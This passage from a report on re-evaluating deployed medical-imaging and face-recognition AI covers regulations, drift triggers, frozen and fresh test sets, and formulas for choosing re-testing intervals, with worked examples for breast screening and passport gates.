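| British post-market surveillance regulations | Manufacturer | Safety reports every one or two years for medium- and high-risk devices |
| British medical radiation regulations | Hospital | None |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Safety reports every one or two years for medium- and high-risk devices |
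| EU AI Act | Manufacturer and user | Yearly reports on some police searches |
| NIST face recognition tests | Nobody (developers volunteer) | None |

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to get that permission in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes each intended change, how the company will develop and test it, and its likely impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to link each foreseeable update to testing and monitoring protocols, and to follow those protocols exactly.

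In the December 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA allows a plan to cover support for new makes, models and versions of imaging equipment. It also allows changes at a single hospital if the plan explains which local conditions call for them. A mammography vendor could probably use such a plan to prepare for recalibration after a machine upgrade.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to state how often they expect to update the software, which could be once a year or less, or continuously, but this is not a testing schedule. A manufacturer can never make the planned changes and still not breach its plan, so the plan alone won't protect a hospital whose unchanged model is slowly getting worse.

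The rule for comparing new devices with earlier ones does guard against slow decline across versions. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. The manufacturer must compare the new device with the earlier one as it was before any changes made under a plan. Small losses from those changes therefore can't gradually lower the standard, unless the FDA clears a later version that includes them.

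The FDA is still gathering ideas about how AI devices perform in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) set no requirements but asked what organisations measure, over what period, and what prompts them to look more closely. It observed that developers and others evaluate many devices mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. In November 2026, Schabacker said that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals, but he gave no timetable.

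In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The paper is neither guidance nor policy (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). If the FDA adopted this approach, the timing of later checks would matter more, because patients would be using the devices while some of the evidence was missing.

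British manufacturers must run a surveillance system proportionate to a device's risk and monitor the device's performance throughout its life. The strengthened rules took effect on 16 June 2025, not on 1 October 2024 as the Royal College of Radiologists states. British and EU law require safety reports that summarise what surveillance has found, including complaints and incidents. A manufacturer could probably complete one without testing its model on new labelled images.

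British hospitals have a narrower duty under the radiation regulations, which changed on 1 October 2024. They must keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The inventory includes each product's current version and year of installation, but the year is not precise enough for tracing a sudden change in recall rates. The inventory may also omit the X-ray machine's own software, which is what changed in Grampian. A department that records the exact date of every update to its AI and scanners will find the cause of a sudden change much faster.

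The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. The Act doesn't set a re-evaluation interval, but if the provider's instructions include one, a hospital could be required to follow it. EU lawmakers have postponed the start of these duties.

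### Police and border agencies

NIST's face recognition tests are voluntary, and developers choose which versions to submit. NIST runs the tests on photographs it supplies, so a good result doesn't establish that a police force has chosen a suitable threshold or that its cameras work well. A force that keeps an old version learns little about its system from a newer version's result. It can still use the error rates NIST publishes for different lengths of time between photographs to estimate how the ageing of its photographs will affect the version it owns.

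Under the AI Act, police who use face recognition to identify people in recorded images will have to report every year to the authorities that supervise AI and data protection. The reports cover how police use the system, and the Act doesn't require a new measurement of error rates for them. The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out one-to-one checks that someone is who they claim to be, so an ordinary passport gate generally falls outside these duties.

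In Britain, a more general law can require testing. In Bridges v South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never satisfied itself that its face recognition software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The duty is continuing, which suggests that a single test before installation may not be enough, but the court did not say when to repeat it.

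### When no radiologist reads the image

Most hospital audits use radiologists' reports as labels. A hospital that lets AI report normal chest X-rays on its own would lose those labels for every image the AI clears. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that this makes the usual discrepancy audits impossible. The hospital also cannot rely on staff to report mistakes, because staff report few incidents involving medical devices.

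AI cannot yet report normal X-rays on its own in the UK, where radiation regulations require a human operator to sign each report. In Europe, the company Oxipit has a CE mark that allows it to sell a product for this purpose. Studies have measured sensitivities above 99% at thresholds chosen for autonomous use, but specificity was only 28% to 67%. Radiologists would therefore still read many normal X-rays, along with nearly all the abnormal ones. Because they would not read the X-rays the AI cleared, their reports would reveal its false alarms but not its misses.

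Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the images that the AI calls normal. The number they need depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 40,000 are abnormal, and its AI has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%. The AI clears 30,000 normal X-rays and 400 abnormal ones, so 1.3% of its "normal" reports are wrong. If sensitivity falls to 98%, the share doubles to 2.6%.

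The hospital needs about 630 re-readings for an 80% chance of detecting that change, according to the sample-size formula for a single rate. Collecting them takes about a year if the hospital re-reads 2% of the cleared images. Re-reading 10% shortens this to two and a half months, but the hospital then has to do a tenth of the reading that the AI had saved.

Detecting an increase in rare, serious misses takes far more re-readings. If one cleared image in a thousand hid a lung cancer and that rate doubled, the hospital would need about 8,000 re-readings to have the same chance of noticing. Re-reading 10% of cleared images, it would take more than two and a half years to reach that number. The hospital could also check which patients with a "normal" report later turned out to have cancer, but that information arrives late.

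The sample of X-rays used to re-evaluate a model has to be random. UK data protection law may give patients the right to refuse a fully automated report, and radiologists would then read their X-rays. Those readings can't replace the random sample, because patients who refuse may differ from those who don't.

It would also help if the radiologists didn't know which images the AI had cleared, since they may look less carefully at an X-ray already labelled normal. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some of the AI's "normal" images into radiologists' work for another reason. People who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like. The same images could serve both purposes, but the radiologists would need to use the same definition of "normal" as the AI, or harmless signs of old age could count as misses.

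### Local judgement or a fixed minimum

Brady and colleagues come closest to naming an interval, but their wording varies. In their key statements, they call for re-evaluating the performance of every AI model in clinical use at least once a year. In their take-home points, they ask only for a yearly review of whether an assessment is needed. In the main text, they describe yearly testing as one option for models that a hospital can't easily monitor in real time, or whose failure wouldn't immediately affect patients. They also recommend extra checks when the equipment, patients or model version changes, and continuous monitoring before any model works autonomously.

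Letting each hospital decide how often to check its models makes sense partly for practical reasons. The Mayo Clinic runs one algorithm three times a week and another 8,000 times, and the two don't need the same monitoring schedule. Brady and colleagues expect a continuous monitoring system to be too expensive for most institutions to build. The Royal College says many checks can be light, so that monitoring doesn't use up the time the AI saves.

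Testing at a fixed interval can also give false reassurance when labels are scarce. Suppose a hospital sees a condition only 20 times a year, and the AI's sensitivity starts at 90%. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the hospital can raise an alarm only if the AI finds 15 cases or fewer. If sensitivity then falls to 85%, the yearly test will detect the drop only 17% of the time, so the hospital would usually conclude that nothing had changed, despite meeting the requirement.

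The strongest evidence for a fixed minimum is a European survey, cited by Brady and colleagues, in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their AI's accuracy. Without a minimum, a department with too few radiologists has good reason to postpone an audit, and a gradual decline in accuracy gives it no obvious reason to stop postponing. An unaudited department also lacks the data to judge the risk.

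In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found that only 34 of the 1,357 FDA-cleared devices had links to registered prospective trials. The others may still have been tested for accuracy, but a hospital can rarely point to a trial to justify leaving a product unchecked.

Requiring a check at least once a year seems justified if each hospital can choose its own test. Each department could report what it measured, how many labelled cases it used, and the smallest drop in performance it could have detected. The hospital with 20 cases would have to admit that it couldn't rule out a serious decline, which would give it a clear reason to pool its cases with other hospitals.

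## Deriving a re-evaluation schedule

A yearly check would come too late for a model that loses six percentage points a year, as the web search models did. It would be needlessly frequent for a leading face recognition algorithm that loses a tenth of a point. An owner can instead work out the longest safe interval from how fast the model could lose accuracy, how much loss is acceptable, and how long a problem takes to find and fix. The calculation is ordinary arithmetic, not a published standard:

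longest interval = (tolerance − measurement error) / fastest plausible loss per year − time to label − time to fix.

Suppose a hospital measures its model's accuracy at 90% and will accept nothing below 87%, a tolerance of 3 points. The measurement could be wrong by 1 point, and the model could lose 2 points a year, so its accuracy could fall to 87% in (3 − 1)/2, or one year. If labelling takes three months and fixing the model takes another three, the hospital has to draw its next sample within six months of the last one.

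Subtracting the measurement error from the tolerance allows for the possibility that the last test overstated the model's accuracy by a point. The schedule must also allow time for labelling and fixing, because the model keeps losing accuracy during both. In the worst case here, the model loses 1 point before the new sample is taken, half a point while experts label the sample and another half before the fix takes effect. With the 1-point measurement error, the total is exactly 3 points.

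The six-month limit applies only if the last test found no loss. Any measured loss is also subtracted from the tolerance. After a measured loss of 1 point, the hospital has (3 − 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5 years, or six months, from the date of the sample, and labelling and fixing take all of that time. The hospital therefore has to start the fix as soon as the result arrives, even though a 1-point loss could be due to chance. If labelling or fixing were faster, it would have time to test again first.

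A larger sample can shorten the interval because it takes longer to label. Four times as many cases would cut the error from one point to half a point, which would raise the first term from 12 months to 15. But the same experts would need 12 months to label them instead of three, and the interval would fall to zero. With enough extra experts to finish in three months, the interval would rise to nine months.

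If the answer is zero or negative, no testing schedule can keep the loss within the tolerance. The owner then has to change one of the inputs or add another safeguard, such as having a person review every result.

### When the assumptions fail

The rate of performance loss is the hardest input to estimate. A developer with a dated archive can build a drift matrix like those of Holzinger and Colletti, in which each cell one year ahead of the training data gives an estimate of a year's loss. The developer should use a figure near the top of the range, not the average. A hospital that can't retrain its product can estimate the loss by running the product on stored, labelled images from successive years. Losses caused by harder images count too, because patients still get wrong answers, although retraining may not recover those losses.

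The formula assumes this loss is steady. In the Clarkson University photographs of children, the false non-match rate rose by 1.4 points a year at first, then by 4.2 and later by 8.0. With the hospital's other inputs, the formula gives an interval of 11 months at a rate of 1.4 but no valid interval at 4.2. An owner who relied on the first few years of data would therefore test far too rarely later. Seasonal changes also violate the assumption, since accuracy can fall much faster between January and July than it does from one year to the next.

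The formula also assumes no step changes. The software upgrade in Grampian immediately tripled an AI's recall rate, and no practical re-evaluation interval protects against a change that sudden. The formula further assumes that the fix restores the lost accuracy, but a new threshold may recover only part of it.

### Calendar, event and drift triggers

A calendar trigger starts a check on a fixed date. It doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so it can find a slow decline or a change in doctors' criteria that leaves the images looking the same. It also lets a hospital book its radiologists in advance. It typically misses a sudden change soon after a check. With a six-month interval and three months of labelling, the hospital could take nine months to discover it.

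An event trigger starts a check when something known to affect results changes, such as a scanner, its software, the AI version or the group of patients. The owner knows the date of the change and can compare each machine's results before and after it. This works well for step changes, but it misses gradual ones and any event that nobody reports.

Vendors' reports of updates can be vague. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) examined 416 AI medical devices and found that vendors had reported at least one update for 101 of them. Vendors reported retraining only six devices on new data, while they reported changing the input signals that 21 accept and making unspecified changes to the models in 22. A hospital that re-tested only after an announced retraining would miss most updates.

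A drift trigger starts a check when recent images or outputs differ from earlier ones. It is most useful for unplanned changes, such as the arrival of COVID-19. It can miss a change in how images relate to their correct labels, a slow change if the reference window keeps moving, and almost any change at a clinic with few images. An alarm is therefore a good reason to check early, but scheduled checks are still needed when there are no alarms.

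An owner can use all three and re-test at whichever trigger comes first. The calendar then limits how long a gradual loss can go unnoticed, and the other two prompt an earlier re-test when there is some warning.

### Studies that compare the triggers

Researchers have compared these triggers mainly as ways to decide when to retrain a model. The results only partly carry over to re-evaluation, because labeling is often the most expensive part of a re-evaluation, and many of these experiments assume the labels are already available.

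*Modyn* (Böther, Robroek and colleagues, 2023) replayed yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013, continuing to train a small convolutional network each time a trigger fired and scoring whichever version was in service at the time. The drift triggers compared the network's internal representations of recent and earlier portraits. The count for the five-year schedule is an estimate based on the length of the test.

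| Trigger | Times retrained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1% |
| Every three years | 26 | 92.8% |
| Every five years | about 15 | 92.4% |
| Drift, automatic threshold | 14 | 92.7% |
| Drift, fixed threshold | 8 | 90.1% |
| Drift, fixed threshold, longer comparison window | 3 | 88% |

Retraining every three years instead of every year took two-thirds less work and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Using the automatic drift trigger gave only 0.3 points more accuracy than a five-year schedule with about the same number of retrainings. The trigger fires when the latest drift score is in the top 5% of the previous 15 scores. Even if nothing changed, a new score would exceed all 15 about once in 16 checks, so some of the retrainings may have come at arbitrary times. The fixed threshold needs tuning, and an owner can't know the best setting in advance.

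On a dataset of paper titles, where accuracy declined slowly, the best fixed-threshold drift trigger only roughly matched the five-year schedule. Böther and colleagues also tried retraining whenever measured accuracy fell below a set level. They call this simple and effective if labels are available, but labels are hard to get in medicine.

Other researchers put a price on retraining. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up

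α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period,

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. If the error rate starts near zero and rises steadily by r a year after each retraining, the total is lowest with an interval of about √(2α/r) years. For example, suppose a model reads 100,000 images a year, its error rate rises by 2 points a year, and one retraining costs as much as 1,000 errors. Then α is 0.01 and the best interval is one year. If retraining costs four times as much, the best interval is two years. The owner should still test sooner if the tolerance requires it, since the cheapest schedule may allow too large a loss.

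Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. T is the number of periods, α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of a whole period of wrong answers, and L is the most that the error rate can change when the training data is one period fresher. With ten periods, an L of 1 percentage point and a retraining that costs as much as a whole period of wrong answers (α = 1), the limit is 10 − √(1/0.01) = 0, so retraining isn't worthwhile.

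Their own method forecasts the accuracy of current and future models from past results and retrains when the forecast costs favour it. They tested it on seven datasets, but only one contained images, which were photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras. On that dataset, the method's cost score was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for the best drift detector, 3.75 for a fixed schedule and 2.50 for a perfect schedule chosen in hindsight. The result comes from three trials, and the team allowed a different type of network at each step, so the losses don't come only from models ageing.

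The fixed schedule in that comparison was a version of the method in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023). Their main idea is to weight each error by how closely the case resembles those the model has to judge. If a mammography model is getting worse on a type of machine that a hospital doesn't own, the hospital has little reason to retrain it. One of their rules is to retrain when the loss since the last training adds up to a set total. With a total of 3 points, three periods with a 1-point loss each would trigger retraining, which would not happen under a rule that required a 2-point loss in a single period.

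The strongest evidence for a calendar-based schedule comes from a study that used no images. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 simulations with a simple linear model, using artificial data, network traffic and loan records. These are the accuracies on the artificial data after the shift began, with the model fixed between retrainings.

| Trigger | Abrupt shift | Gradual shift | Recurring shift |
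|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error rate above a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical test for a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Each simulation allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The error threshold used most of them on random fluctuations before the shift. The statistical test often missed gradual change because old and new errors never differed sharply. The threshold's advantage under recurring shift could be due to chance.

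Dasari's threshold performed poorly partly because, at 27%, it was close to the normal error rate of about 24%. An error rate calculated from 200 predictions has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone would often push it over the threshold. A better-tuned control chart might have performed much better. The simulation also assumed that labels arrived immediately.

Dasari also found that when retraining and installation took 520 steps and the schedule called for a new model every 500, every second retraining was skipped. A hospital would face the same problem if its labelling and repairs took longer than its testing interval.

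*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) also draws its evidence for drift triggers from loan records, not images. Over nine years, annual retraining gave an average AUC of 0.661 at a cost of 45 units, a drift-triggered policy gave 0.641 at a cost of 12, and a model that never changed gave 0.608. The drift-triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, which adds up to only 7 units under the paper's own cost values. Counting the initial training would explain the other 5.

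That policy therefore achieved about 60% of the gain in AUC with one retraining, but Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years of data they tested it on. An owner choosing thresholds in advance would probably do worse. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* by Valli V and Ji (2026) reports a comparison on flight delays, but it adds little because the classifier performed close to chance.

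Together, these studies support a calendar-based schedule as the default for gradual shift. Dasari suggests adding drift-triggered retraining to a regular schedule but did not test this combination.

### Frozen and fresh test sets

A model's score can change because the software has changed or because the patients and images have. For example, if a hospital updated its model between 2023 and 2026, a change in score over that period could come from either or both. To separate the two effects, the model's owner needs both a frozen test set, which stays the same for years, and a fresh labelled sample of current cases.

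| | Frozen set from 2023 | Fresh sample from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 84% |
| New model | 88% | 89% |

The old model had lost 6 points on current cases, and the update recovered 5 of them but made the model 2 points worse on the older cases. A hospital that measured only the old model in 2023 and the new one in 2026 would see 90% and 89%, and might conclude that little had changed.

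In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), FDA researchers Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues call the 6 points "potential" and the 5 points "learning". The change in the headline score is learning minus potential, here −1. Their third measure, retention, is the new model's average score on earlier test sets, with older sets counting for less. Here there is only one earlier set, so retention is the score on that set, 88%.

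A frozen set is good at detecting software changes because an unchanged model should always give the same answers to the same images. If the answers differ, someone has changed the model, the threshold or the way the system prepares the images. The comparison is also precise. Suppose a frozen set of 1,000 images includes 40 that only the old model gets right and 20 that only the new model gets right. The 2-point difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with about 1.4 if each model were tested on a separate sample of 1,000.

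But a frozen set can't reveal a change in the world, because all its images predate the change. In Grampian, the AI would have recalled the same women from a frozen set before and after the X-ray machines' upgrade. The owner therefore also needs to run the old model on the fresh sample, which means asking the vendor to keep the old version available after an update.

Burgon and colleagues tested their measures on chest X-rays, gradually replacing images from one source or type of X-ray equipment with images from another. When only the last layer of the network could keep learning, performance declined at each update. Measured learning stayed below potential while retention was fairly stable, so the network was failing to adapt rather than forgetting. In another experiment, the model scored highest when the new test set was easiest for its predecessor, and a hospital could easily have mistaken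 the easier test set for an improvement in the model. The team used equal numbers of sick and healthy patients throughout, so the experiments don't show how the measures behave when a disease becomes more common.

A frozen set becomes less useful if developers tune new versions to it, so the owner should keep it away from the vendor. It also becomes less representative as equipment and patients change. The owner can keep the original set and freeze each fresh sample after use, which builds a series of dated sets.

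### The protocol in order

The owner first sets a tolerance for each error rate that matters, before seeing any new results. A screening service might accept a 5-point loss of sensitivity and a 2-point rise in recalls. With only a single tolerance for overall accuracy, a model could miss many cancers and still pass because of its correct results for healthy women.

Next, the owner should assemble the frozen set, with examples from every machine and the most important patient groups, and run it whenever the software changes. The owner should also store the original images so that later versions of the software can process them.

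The fresh sample has to represent the cases the model now handles, including those it classified as normal. The owner draws it at random or weights it to correct for deliberate oversampling. If several images come from one person, the owner should treat them as one group when calculating the margin of error. The experts should label the images without seeing the model's outputs.

Results for subgroups come next, with the number of cases beside each rate. The subgroups should include machines and sites as well as age and sex, since many of the largest drops in performance have followed equipment changes. The owner should decide in advance which subgroups' results can trigger action on their own, because when there are many subgroups, some will look worse by chance.

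The owner also needs a log of failures between tests. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, recommends recording the model version, the scanner, the AI's output, the final diagnosis, and whether and why the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's output. The study suggests retraining on some of the disputed cases. Those cases can then no longer be used for testing.

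The log has to be kept at least until the next evaluation is complete. In the NHS simulation of AI monitoring by Luis and colleagues, the platform kept its raw data for only 30 days. By the time the team extracted the second hospital trust's data, it was too late to re-analyse the images and outputs, so the re-analysis covers only one trust.

Finally, the owner applies a decision rule written before the test. The rule should cover unclear results. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 87% and the model scores 89% on a sample of 500 cases, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. The true accuracy could be as low as 86.7%, so the model hasn't clearly passed or failed. The rule might then require testing another 500 cases within three months, with a person reviewing every output until then.

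A rule based on the lower limit is safer than one based on the average. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained the same kinds of model many times to recognise places in mines from phone magnetometer readings. One configuration sometimes worked well and sometimes failed completely. Its average score comfortably passed their test, but its worst 5% of training runs scored more than ten times below chance. They therefore decide whether to use a model based on its 5% quantile, the score that 95% of runs exceed.

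The team also re-tested unchanged models after 34 months, with a new phone and a person whose data was not in the training set. The 5% quantile of precision was 0.39, far above chance. But it varied by about 0.08 depending on which places the team included, several times more than between training runs. Although the study used no images, a hospital faces the same problem if it tests a model mostly on easy cases or on its newest scanner.

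### A breast-screening detector

A hypothetical service performs 30,000 screens a year, with about 180 cancers, using an AI with a sensitivity of 90%. It tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points. The Grampian and London cases don't give a yearly rate of gradual loss, so the service assumes 2 points. In six months it collects 90 cancers, which give a margin of error of 5.2 points, more than the tolerance. A full year of cancers reduces the margin to 3.7 points. The first term of the formula is then eight months, which is shorter than the year needed to collect the cancers.

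Five such services that pool their results would collect 450 cancers in six months, with a margin of 2.3 points. The first term is (5 − 2.3)/2 years, or 16 months. Subtracting six months to collect the cases, one for biopsy results and three for a fix leaves about six months between evaluations. These evaluations cover only cancers that screening finds, so the services should also check interval cancers later, when the records are complete.

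Between these checks, each service charts the recall rate for each machine. When a machine's software changes, the service can ignore the AI's output for that machine until it has a few hundred new scores. If the recall rate has moved by more than 2 points, the AI stays off until someone resets the threshold and checks it on labelled images. Kelly and colleagues recommend introducing AI in phases so each site can calibrate its threshold first.

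When the vendor updates the AI, the service runs both versions on its frozen set of mammograms and lists the cancers that only the old version flagged. It could schedule the calendar check alongside existing equipment reviews. In the United States, a federal programme already conducts ongoing reviews of mammography providers' equipment, staff and image quality. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* cites a proposal to use that programme as a model for checking AI.

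### A border face-matching system

Ageing faces may cause errors at a passport gate without causing performance drift. If people renew ten-year passports at a steady pace, the average age of the photographs stays at about five years, so the errors caused by ageing stay roughly constant. But if everyone in a new traveller programme enrols in the first year and nobody returns for another photograph, those errors keep rising.

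Suppose such a programme tolerates a 1-point rise in its false non-match rate and can measure the rate to within 0.3 points. In NIST's mugshot searches, the miss rate of SenseTime's version 003 rose by less than 0.2 points a year. With three months each for labelling and fixing, the formula gives (1 − 0.3)/0.2 − 0.5, or three years. The miss rate of Innovatrics's version 005 rose by up to 2.2 points a year, which leaves no safe interval, so the programme would need new photographs or a better algorithm. Both rates come from database searches with a very strict threshold, and the rise would probably be smaller at a gate that makes one-to-one comparisons.

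A test will often be due before the three-year limit, because a new gate camera, an algorithm upgrade or a decision to admit younger travellers should each trigger one. For upgrades, the frozen set needs pairs of photographs taken up to ten years apart, because an upgrade can make results worse on old photographs alone, as SenseTime's did.

False rejections are easy to label because an officer checks the travellers whom the gate turns away. The programme should report these errors by elapsed time, age, sex and camera, and log repeated attempts. False matches are harder to find because nobody checks the people the gate accepts. The programme can estimate the false match rate by comparing photographs of different people. Ten thousand travellers provide about 50 million pairs, although the pairs aren't independent because each photograph appears in many of them. Most random pairs are easy to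 tell apart, but an impostor would probably borrow the passport of someone who looks like them, so the test should include many pairs of people of the same sex and similar age.
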